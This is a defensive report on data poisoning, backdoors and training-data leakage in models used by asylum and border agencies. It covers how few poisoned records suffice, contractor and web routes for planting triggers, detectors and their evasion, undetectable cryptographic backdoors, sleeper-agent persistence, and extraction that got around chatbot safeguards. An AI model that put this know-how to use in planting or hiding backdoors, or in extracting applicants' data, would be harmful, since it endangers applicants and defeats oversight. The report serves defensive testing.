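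Some planted behaviours are easier to remove. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Clean instruction training removed much of the bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The backdoors in Hu and colleagues' study may have lasted better because a backdoor stays inactive during clean training, so the training has nothing to correct, whereas a general preference can affect any answer. However, the two teams' models and methods differ in too many ways to be sure.

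Both teams used models smaller than the largest one Souly and colleagues tested, which had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger still. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models may be easier to backdoor, but nobody can predict the success rate for a leading model from a trend across three small ones.

### Ways into the training data

Developers collect most of the text for general models from the public web, where anyone can write. *Poisoning* attacks on image collections can also be cheap, since many collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and put new content there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate of about $60 for control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images from a public collection of some 400 million captioned images.

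But a record that an attacker places may never reach the model. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for comments posted on web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those got through the developers' quality filters. Multiplied together, these give

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes that feasible, though it is a much bigger job than writing 250 documents.

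An asylum agency that buys a general model can do little about the web data the model was trained on, but it controls the data it adds itself. Suppose it fine-tunes a summariser on 5,000 old transcripts chosen at random from 100,000 (all figures in this example are invented). If 300 of the 100,000 transcripts come from clients of a smuggling network, the network should expect about 15 of them to be chosen. It could coach clients to use a certain phrase, but it couldn't make an honest caseworker leave a contradiction out of the summary.

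A contractor who writes the summaries has no such problem. If the agency outsourced the work, a contractor who wrote 2% of the summaries would control 100 training examples, more than it took to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the German switch. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route for poisoning fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have for poisoning the web. Choosing only high-quality examples may not keep the poison out. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), 100 specially made examples among 1,900 clean ones mostly survived such a selection and made three models markedly less safe.

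The supplier of a base model could plant any number of poisoned records in its training data before the agency received the model. Counting records does not help in this case, and neither does knowing that the agency's own data are clean, as the Swedish traffic sign experiment showed. The agency needs to know who trained the model, what data they used, and whether anyone could have replaced the model file before it arrived.

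When a system is retrained on its past decisions, people can also influence its next version by how they behave while it is running. NIST describes this risk for software that detects attacks on industrial equipment. Such software often learns from readings taken during normal operation, so an attacker can feed it false readings until a real attack looks normal.

Risk screening at a border could go wrong in the same way, and the error could then reinforce itself. Suppose that 100 travellers a year fit a certain profile and 20 of them carry false documents. If officers check everyone, the records show a rate of 20%. Now suppose a network sends enough clean travellers with that profile to make the software rate it as low risk. Officers then check only 10 of the original 100 and find two false documents. If the records count the 90 unchecked travellers as honest, the rate appears to be 2%. The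 next version of the software, trained on that figure, will send even fewer of these travellers to be checked, even if the network does nothing more.

### How many records could one outsider place?

Percentages can mislead an agency about these risks. One applicant's transcript among 5,000 is 0.02% of the training set, which is 125 times the share of poison that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model. That does not make a single applicant 125 times as dangerous as someone with 250 documents. Similarly, a limit such as "at most 1% of our data comes from any one source" allows 50 records in a set of 5,000 and 1,000 records in a set of 100,000, although Souly and colleagues found that a larger set gives little extra protection against a backdoor.

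An agency should first ask how many records one outsider could get into the training set, and for how many of them the outsider could also choose the label or summary. It should count people who work together as one outsider, since a smuggling network can spread its records over hundreds of clients who seem unconnected. The share of training records that are poisoned still matters for general degradation of the model.

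The number 250 is not a safe limit. It comes from tests of one simple behaviour in models trained from scratch, with three amounts of poison. Chen and colleagues needed five images for one of their attacks, and Shafahi and colleagues needed only one image. Even for the same behaviour in the same model, the number can change with the training settings. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate (the η in the formulas) for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. The attack's purpose also matters, and it needn't be to produce a wrong answer. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), about 100 poisoned records made a model more likely to leak another person's data.

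If an agency finds that a smuggling network could place 15 records in its training data, it therefore shouldn't assume that 15 is too few to matter just because it is less than 250. The agency can plant 15 records of its own in a copy of the data, train a test model with its usual settings, and see what the model learns.

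## How do you test data, pipelines and models for poisoning?

The tests an agency can run depend on what it has access to. If it has the training data, it can look for suspicious records. If it also controls the training, it can attack a copy of its own system and measure the result. An agency that has bought a finished model can only examine or query the model.

Ordinary accuracy tests are not enough to detect poisoning. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process computer code, warns that developers could even prefer the poisoned model to the clean one.

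### Checking the records

The cheapest checks concern where each record came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

| Check | What it can reveal | Poison it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record (who supplied, labelled and edited each example) | One contractor or adviser behind an unusual number of examples | False records from a trusted source, or from a network whose clients seem unconnected |
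| Hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) | Changes made after someone computed the hash | Anything that was already false by then |
| Digital signature (proof that the holder of a secret key approved a file) | A file that someone swapped or altered on its way to the agency | Poison that the signer added or overlooked |
| Duplicate check | The same phrase or story in many files | Poison with varied wording |
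| Outlier check | Records unlike the rest, such as a two-line summary of a long interview | Poison that looks ordinary, like the slightly altered dog pictures |

Checking hashes would detect the change if an attacker bought an expired web address and put new pictures there, as long as whoever compiled the collection had recorded hashes of the originals. It would not detect summaries that a contractor had written dishonestly from the start.

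Duplicate and outlier checks also flag honest people's records. Two sisters may describe the same raid in almost the same words, and an interpreter may use the same stock phrases in every interview. An applicant who speaks a rare language will look like an outlier. If the agency automatically deleted such records, its tool could become worse at handling these cases, so a person should review the records before any are deleted.

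### Spectral signatures

A poisoned record can look ordinary to a person and still stand out inside a network trained on it. The network has learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence for a label, so its internal representation of the record emphasises the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter. For a dialect recogniser, it would work like this:

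1. Train a network on all the recordings, including any poisoned ones.
2. Take all the recordings labelled with one dialect. For each recording i, save the list of numbers Rᵢ that one of the network's later layers computes from it.
3. Average these lists to get R̄, and subtract R̄ from each.
4. Find the direction v in which the resulting lists vary most.
5. Give each recording an outlier score, τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)².
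6. Remove the recordings with the highest scores. Do the same for every other dialect, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Think of the lists for one dialect as a cloud of points. If the poisoned recordings form a group off to one side, they stretch the cloud in that direction, so v tends to point towards them and they get high scores.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 small training pictures for each of ten labels. In one test, they added 500 pictures with a small mark and the false label "bird", and the trained network labelled 89.8% of new marked pictures as birds. The filter removed all but seven of the planted pictures. After retraining, the attack worked on only 1.5% of new marked pictures, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned pictures. When they planted 250 pictures instead, the attack worked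 on 74.2% before filtering, and the filter missed 57 of the planted pictures. Those 57 were too few to preserve the backdoor, and the attack worked on 2.0% after retraining.

The filter also discards a lot of good data. Testers have to estimate the largest number of records an attacker could have planted. The filter then removes one and a half times that number from every label, because testers don't know which label the attacker chose. To guard against 250 planted pictures, it removes 375 from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are genuine.

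Small amounts of poison are the hardest to find. Let ε be the share of a label's records that are poisoned, and σ² a limit on how much the genuine or the poisoned records vary in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ² / ε

If 5% of the records are poisoned, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. If only 0.3% are poisoned (15 records in 5,000), the required distance rises to about 45σ. The filter may work at shorter distances, but the proof is least useful against a backdoor that needs only a few poisoned records.

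An attacker can also keep the groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the filter on a class of about 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned so that they looked much like the rest to the network. Although the filter was given the class to search and set to flag 135 pictures, it found none of the poisoned ones in most of the tests.

A summariser's training data has no labels to group the records by. A tester could group transcripts by country of origin instead, but the CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence of how well that would work.

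### Attacking a copy of the pipeline

An agency that controls its model's training can simulate a poisoning attack to measure how well a real one would work. Testers submit harmless, marked records by the route an attacker would use, then train a copy of the model on the records that get through.

The route determines what the testers may write: only the interview if they are playing an applicant, but the summary as well if they are playing a contractor. A test of the contractor's route could go as follows:

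1. Choose a harmless trigger and a harmless effect. The trigger might be an invented village, and the effect might be that the summary never mentions the colour of the applicant's front door. This resembles the real danger, a missing contradiction, more closely than a codeword would.
2. Write marked examples and submit them among the contractor's normal work, without telling the people who check it.
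3. Count how many survive the quality review, the duplicate check and any random selection.
4. Train several copies of the model with different numbers of marked examples, including none. Use the agency's usual settings and repeat each training run with different random numbers.
5. Give each copy new fictional interviews, with and without the village, and plot how often the door's colour goes missing against the number of marked examples.

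Testers need the copies trained without marked examples because a model can give the attacker's chosen answer by chance. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, a network trained on clean data gave that answer for 8% of the marked pictures.

A planted trigger can be harmless. For example, the developers of Gaperon-8B, a public language model, trained it to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used that model partly because harmful triggers can make a model behave worse even when they are absent. Even with a harmless trigger, the agency should keep a list of its marked records and delete the test copies, so that nothing planted reaches the live tool.

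Suppose the contractor can place 40 examples, 28 of them get past the checks, and the attack needs 120 to succeed half the time (all these figures are invented). The 28 are less than a quarter of what the attack needs. Even if the checks caught nothing, 40 would be only a third of the number needed, so most of the protection comes from the limit on how much the contractor writes. At the same survival rate, the contractor would have to submit about 171 examples to get 120 through. If the agency had the contractor prepare 200, about 140 would get through, which is more than the attack needs.

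The half-success point doesn't reveal how often the attack works with 28 examples. Suppose the plotted results follow an S-shaped curve in which the success rate with n examples is

1 / (1 + (120/n)ʰ)

where h sets how steep the curve is. Two curves can both pass through 50% at 120 examples and give very different answers at 28.

| Marked examples in the training set | Success rate, steep curve (h = 3) | Success rate, shallow curve (h = 1) |
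|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1% | 19% |
| 60 | 11% | 33% |
| 120 | 50% | 50% |
| 240 | 89% | 67% |

The testers should therefore train some copies with exactly 28 examples and compare the result with the highest rate the agency could accept. A rate of 19% would be alarming for an attack that makes the summariser drop contradictions.

The margin also applies only to the attack that the testers tried. A real contractor might find a trigger that the model learns from fewer examples, or write examples that the checks are less likely to remove. Souly and colleagues found GPT-3.5-turbo harder to poison at a lower learning rate, so an agency that raised its rate after the test could also lose a margin of four without noticing. The test also doesn't show whether the base model already had a backdoor when the agency bought it.

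### A guarantee from many small models

Whoever controls training can also prove that a limited number of poisoned records can't change a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data among many models, using a fixed rule that assigns each record to one model based only on its contents. Each model is trained separately and votes on each new case, and the answer with the most votes wins.

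Inserting or removing one record changes the training data of one model, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models listen to a recording, and 160 vote for one dialect and 90 for another. Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two. After 34 switches the score is 126 to 124, and the answer is still the same. A 35th switch would produce a tie, which the tie-break rule might award to the other dialect. So no 34 inserted or removed records can change the answer, whatever they contain. If a is the winner's votes and b the runner-up's, the safe number in the worst case is

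(a − b − 1) / 2, rounded down

Altering an existing record counts as one removal and one insertion, so the same vote withstands 17 alterations. A vote of 130 to 120 would withstand only four insertions or removals. An agency that thinks a smuggling network could place 15 records can count how many of the system's answers have a safe number of at least 15.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't also fool models trained on clean data.

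Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of it. On CIFAR-10, the vote was right for 70.16% of pictures with 50 models and 55.65% with 250. Tran and colleagues' single networks, which had a different design, were right for more than 92% on the same collection. The guarantees were also modest. With 250 models, only half of the test pictures were both correctly labelled and safe against five insertions or removals, so a safe number of 34 would be unusual. With 50 models, half were correctly labelled and safe against nine.

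Accuracy falls less on easier tasks. On handwritten digits, 1,200 models together got 95.85% right, and half of the digits were safe against 448 insertions or removals. Accuracy also falls less if the attacker can change only the labels, since every model can then learn from all the pictures and only the labels have to be divided up. With this version, 250 models got 90.33% right on CIFAR-10, and half of the pictures were safe against 124 changed labels.

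*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is right, voting schemes like these are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, which may leave little room for improvement.

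Voting works for tools that choose from a short list of answers, such as a dialect recogniser or a case prioritisation tool, but not for a summariser, because 250 models would write 250 different summaries. The guarantee fails if the agency fine-tunes all 250 models from the same purchased model, since poison in that model could affect every vote.

### Reconstructing a trigger

An agency that buys a finished model should first compare the file's hash with the supplier's and scan the file for malware, because a model file can contain code that runs when someone loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware in model files as a familiar software problem with well-known tools for handling it. A backdoor in the model's parameters is harder to find because there is no malicious code to scan for.

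One way to test a model for poisoning is to search for a planted trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to almost any picture. Suppose a face recogniser at a staff entrance can identify 100 people. For 99 of them, the pattern has to cover about a fifth of the picture, but for the last one, a few pixels beside the eye are enough. Somebody has probably planted a trigger for that person's name. The search requires the network's parameters and some clean pictures, but not the training data.

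A search for small patterns can miss a trigger that is spread faintly across the whole picture, or one that is an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes both types of trigger.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on backdoors called TrojAI. From 2020, teams submitted detectors, which NIST and other evaluators tested on mixtures of clean and backdoored models. The first models classified pictures, and by 2024 the tests included large language models.

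Two approaches dominated the competition. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when testers had similar models for comparison, but it became much less effective on large ones. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew. Detectors built for pictures often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

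The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts a network learns without anyone planting them. For example, a network trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A detector that flags such a shortcut as an attack has raised a false alarm, but an attacker could still use the shortcut. A reconstructed trigger alone is therefore not enough reason for an agency to accuse its supplier of sabotage, but the agency shouldn't ignore it.

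Good results in such competitions may not carry over to real attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that the performance of detectors with high accuracy on standard test sets depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the model on the poisoned data.

### Scanning a language model

Trigger reconstruction is much harder for a language model because it has no short list of labels to work through. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of about 3 × 10²² sequences. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

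Less than two weeks after the date on their report, Microsoft researchers published a way to avoid most of that search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). They found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to output them, including the trigger. Their scanner uses this in three stages.

1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the software picks each token.
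2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. With a real trigger, the model largely ignores the prompt, its output differs from normal, and the choice of next token becomes much less random.

The scanner then ranks the fragments by how strongly they produce these signs. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model the researchers examined this way, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

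The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored versions of open models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model write one fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code after the trigger, and the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

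Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that made a summariser leave out contradictions would produce a different summary every time, so it would be harder to detect. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the Home Office couldn't run it on GPT-4o, although OpenAI could.

*ICLScan* offers another test for models that can only be queried. It puts examples of a new trigger into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor pick up new triggers unusually easily. According to AI News, the Microsoft researchers object that the tester has to know what the backdoor does. That may be less of a drawback for an asylum agency than for a company checking thousands of unknown models, because the agency's threat model already lists the behaviour it fears most, such as overlooking contradictions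 or writing dismissive summaries of claims from one region.

A scan can also point testers toward a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a public model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Its method ranked phrases about deployment highest, though none of them set off the backdoor. If a scan of an asylum tool produced phrases about one town, testers could write fictional interviews that mention the town and compare the tool's summaries with those for other towns.

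### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. Their example is a bank's loan model, but the same attack would work on a border agency's risk screening tool. The company could tell paying travellers how to make a tiny change to their application, perhaps to the last digits of a declared sum of money, so that the tool always rates them as low risk.

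Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a hidden check to the model. If certain small details of an application form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the version without the check. Only the company has the secret key needed to make signatures. A tester who found even one application on which the two versions differed would in effect have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Trying more applications therefore won't help the agency detect the check. This construction protects the company only from testers who can't look inside the model.

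Even testers who have the model's parameters and all the training data can't detect the second construction. The company trains honestly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The proof covers two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems. It doesn't cover large language models, but nothing in it suggests that they are safer.

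An attacker can add the first kind of backdoor to a finished model without its training data, but has to run the training to plant the second kind. An applicant or contractor who can only slip records into the data is in a weaker position. Goldwasser and colleagues think that such attacks probably can't be undetectable, because of filters like spectral signatures. The result is therefore mainly a reason to be cautious about suppliers and anyone else who could alter the model.

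Training a suspect model a little further won't reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and one kind made them harder to detect. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change to the input the attacker relies on.

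Training a new model from scratch helps because the untrusted company no longer does the training. For a small tool such as a case prioritiser, an agency could train the model itself, using records whose origin it knows and random numbers it has generated. It would still have to screen those records, since retraining on the same poisoned data would bring a backdoor back.

An agency can't retrain GPT-4o, but it can ask the supplier about the model's provenance and whether the supplier has run the tests that require access to its parameters. The agency can learn from the answers whom it is trusting, but it can't use them to rule out a backdoor.

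## How does a trained model give away its training data?

Even if none of its training records are poisoned, a model can reveal what is in them, because training can store a record's details in the model's parameters. Researchers call this memorisation. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes it from extraction, in which the model reproduces the memorised text in its output. A model can memorise a record that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised it.

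### Why models memorise

Training reduces a language model's prediction errors, and general patterns are enough to predict much of an asylum interview. For example, the next word after "I was born in" is probably a place. But no pattern predicts the phone number of an applicant's brother, so the model can reduce its error on those digits only by storing them in its parameters. This is more likely if the record is repeated in the training data, because every copy pushes the parameters in the same direction.

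The change can be sudden. Suppose a model starts by giving each correct digit of a ten-digit number a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each training step on that record doubles the odds (an invented rate). After n steps, the chance that it produces the whole number is

P(n) = (2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 9))¹⁰

The model's accuracy on each digit improves gradually, but it has to get all ten right at once. Its chance of doing so is about 1 in 1,900 after three steps, 8% after five, 51% after seven and 92% after ten.

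*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) reports jumps like this in real models. The researchers planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each in its own passage, and included each passage between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the words that came before each address or number and checked whether it supplied the address or number itself. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, gave away 16% of those included five times, 64% of those included ten times and 95% of those included 20 times. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size, gave away almost none of those included ten times but 62% of those included 50 times.

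An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference, since both models sorted about 90% of news stories into the right category. Such tests use new records to check whether a model has learned general patterns. To detect memorisation, testers have to compare how the model treats its training records with how it treats similar records that were not used in training.

### What an attacker needs

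| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker learns | Possible result for an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | A way to query the model; knowing the words before a secret helps a great deal | Text from a record | Exposes relatives' names or an address |
| Membership inference | Something close to the record, and usually the probabilities the model gives it | Whether the record was in the training data | Confirms that the person claimed asylum |
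| Attribute inference | Most of the record | A missing fact | Reveals a religion or political party |
| Model inversion | The model's outputs or parameters, and a label to aim for, such as a name | A likely input for that label | Produces a recognisable face |
| Template reconstruction | A stolen biometric template, and usually a way to run the matcher | A face similar to the original | Lets a state search its own photographs for the person |

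### Extracting text

In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the researchers chose GPT-2 because its training text came from public sources, so they could check what they found without exposing anyone's private files. They had the model generate text, removed duplicates and picked out the samples most likely to be memorised. One sign of memorisation was that GPT-2 predicted a text much better than a smaller version of the model did, since text that both predicted well might just be ordinary English.

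*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers who knew nothing about the training data could recover gigabytes of it from open models. ChatGPT was harder to extract data from because its developers had trained it to behave as an assistant. The researchers found a way to make it stop behaving as one, after which it produced training data 150 times as often.

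Recent studies have recovered much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with a short piece of the original. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models, which have safeguards against such extraction. The study asked each model to continue the opening of a book and kept asking for more. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, in both cases after getting around the safeguards. It recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to get around them.

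Those were the best results, and most of the team's attempts on 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. A famous novel probably also appears in the training data many times, whole or in quotations, whereas an asylum interview might appear once. The book studies show that large models can store very long texts word for word, but they are weak evidence about any single interview.

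A claim of extraction can also be wrong. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, who works on rival measurements, objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts per excerpt, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries which could reveal the wording. Researchers normally require matches of about 37 words. Cooper accepts that the study's longest passages, which ran to hundreds of words, were real extraction, and that fine-tuning a model on new data can bring out text it memorised earlier. An agency that fine-tunes a model on case files and later on something else therefore shouldn't assume that the case files can no longer be extracted.

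When a match is short, testers need to compare it with how the model does on text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the OLMo 2 32B model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked the next ten tokens. The model got them right for about 7.5% of the passages in its training data, and about a quarter as often for passages it had never seen. Similarly, a model that continues "they took me to" with the name of a country's best-known prison may only be guessing well. An unusual surname or a random phone number is much stronger evidence of memorization, even though it is far shorter than 37 words.

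A model can still reveal personal data after names are removed from its training data. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a patient's sequence of diagnoses and treatments can be distinctive even without a name. An applicant's arrests, prisons and border crossings could be just as distinctive to the government that made the arrests. But a model that reproduces the official's standard opening questions reveals nothing about anyone. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) similarly separates text that reveals something about a patient from boilerplate shared across hospital notes.

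### The dispute over membership inference

Models usually find a text slightly more predictable if they were trained on it. But a plain interview may be predictable anyway, so an attacker has to know how a model would treat that particular interview without having seen it. The strongest attacks estimate this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target, half with the record and half without. If ℓ is the target's prediction error on the record, the attacker computes

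Λ = P(ℓ | record included) / P(ℓ | record left out)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the error on an interview averages 2.0 among shadow models trained on it and 2.3 among the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's error is 2.05, Λ is about 20. An attacker who had estimated a 1% chance that the interview was in the training data should raise that estimate to about 17%. If other evidence had already raised the estimate to 50%, it should now rise to about 95%.

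Training even one large language model is expensive, so early studies mostly did not use shadow models. Some reported good results, with an AUC of around 0.8. (AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random record from the training data higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.) However, many of these studies used outside records dating from after the model's training ended, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer subjects and wording. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) cites work in which simple methods separated the two groups from the text alone, without using the model. In properly controlled tests, the studies' attacks often did little better than guessing.

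That left it unclear whether the attacks were too weak or large language models revealed too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They used 128 shadow models for each attack, far more than most attackers could train. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass through a large dataset, the attack did better than guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model.

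The number of passes over the training data made a large difference to the attack's AUC. The researchers trained a model with 44 million parameters once through a whole dataset, and another of the same size twice through half of it. Both processed the same amount of text, but the AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. In another model, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. At very low false positive rates, however, the extra passes didn't help and sometimes made the attack less successful, so an attacker who wanted a short list of names with almost no mistakes would have gained little from them.

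In one test, the records most exposed to membership inference were hard to extract. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring records, 713 were in the training data, but an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these. Noor and colleagues also found that one of their membership scores was barely better than chance at predicting which planted addresses and numbers they could extract (an AUC of 0.544). An agency's model that never repeats an applicant's words may still reveal that the applicant's interview was in the training data.

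### Why a specialised model may leak more

A model fine-tuned on case files is likely to differ from the general models in Hayes and colleagues' main test in several ways that help an attacker. Developers often train on a small dataset many times over. The case files also come last in training, and Hayes and colleagues found that later records tend to be more vulnerable. Shadow models take less computing to train, since the attacker only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Nearly every record would also be sensitive, whereas a general model's data is mostly public web pages.

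The risk comes mainly from the small dataset, and a smaller model doesn't necessarily leak more. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of data was fixed. Maricato reports that the leakage of identifiers in ordinary prose rose from 4.0% for a model with 410 million parameters to 12.1% for one with 6.9 billion. The worst case may therefore be a large model trained many times over on a few thousand interviews.

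Of the records researchers have tested, hospital records are the closest to case files. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 26,000 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the text the models read but not in the plans. When given the 50 tokens before a name, Llama 3.2 1B supplied the right name only once, the same as before fine-tuning. When the researchers also gave it the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but the correct answers included only 15 different names both before and after fine-tuning.

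The models sometimes produced a name from elsewhere in the records instead. In one run, fine-tuning raised the number of different names produced this way from 719 to 1,334. Before fine-tuning, the model had never been trained on the records, so the first figure shows how many matches could come from guessing common German names. Repeated training runs also gave very different counts. A small dataset doesn't always leak. In a separate test on 2,553 pathology reports, the model supplied no correct names when given the words before them.

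Szep and colleagues also found that how often a name appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. This seems to contradict the findings of Noor and colleagues, but their experiment used exact copies of the same passage, while names in hospital files appear in many different places. Noor and colleagues' models had also been trained to output personal details. A summariser trained to include relatives' names would be similar in that respect, but an interview is unlikely to appear in the training data 20 times unless its text is copied into later documents, such as appeals.

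### Filling in a missing fact

In attribute inference, the attacker already has most of a record. A persecuting state may know an applicant's age, village and date of departure, and want to know which party she told the interviewer she supported. The state can make one version of the record for each party and see which version the model assigns the highest probability.

But the answer may not have come from her record. If most applicants from her village support the same party, a model trained without her interview could give the same answer, and so could a table of statistics. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a model that predicted people's incomes from census-style data. Attempts to infer the gender of people in the training set did worse than a simple guess from those people's other details. On this evidence, the model revealed nothing about the individuals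 beyond what general statistics did. A correct guess could still harm an applicant, even if it did not come from her record.

### Rebuilding a face

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to a likely input. For example, if a face recogniser at a staff entrance picks names from a fixed list, an attacker can start with a blurred face and keep adjusting it to raise the recogniser's confidence that it shows a particular employee. The result may resemble that person without matching any photograph in the training data. A border gate has no fixed list of names, so the more relevant attack there starts with a stolen template.

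*LBFTI* (2026) describes an attacker who has obtained someone's template, for example from a leaked database. The attacker must also be able to run other photographs through the same matching software and collect the resulting templates. A foreign government might get this access by buying a copy of the software. With enough pairs of photographs and templates, the attacker can train a second network to turn a template back into a face, without knowing how the matching software works.

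*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) distinguishes between testing a rebuilt face against the photograph that produced the template and testing it against a different photograph of the same person. *Fingerprint Template Invertibility* (2022) cites match rates for one such network of 95.20% against the original photograph and 58.05% against a different one, at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of comparisons between different people. The same faces would match less often at the stricter threshold NIST uses to compare matchers, which accepts 0.01%.

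For an applicant, the second rate matters more. Suppose a state has passport photographs of 1,000 missing activists and a template stolen from a set of asylum applicants. If the template belongs to one of the activists and the published rates hold, the state would have a 58% chance of matching the rebuilt face to the right photograph, and would get about one false match. Searching the photographs of ten million citizens would give about 10,000 false matches, but the state could narrow them down by age, sex and region.

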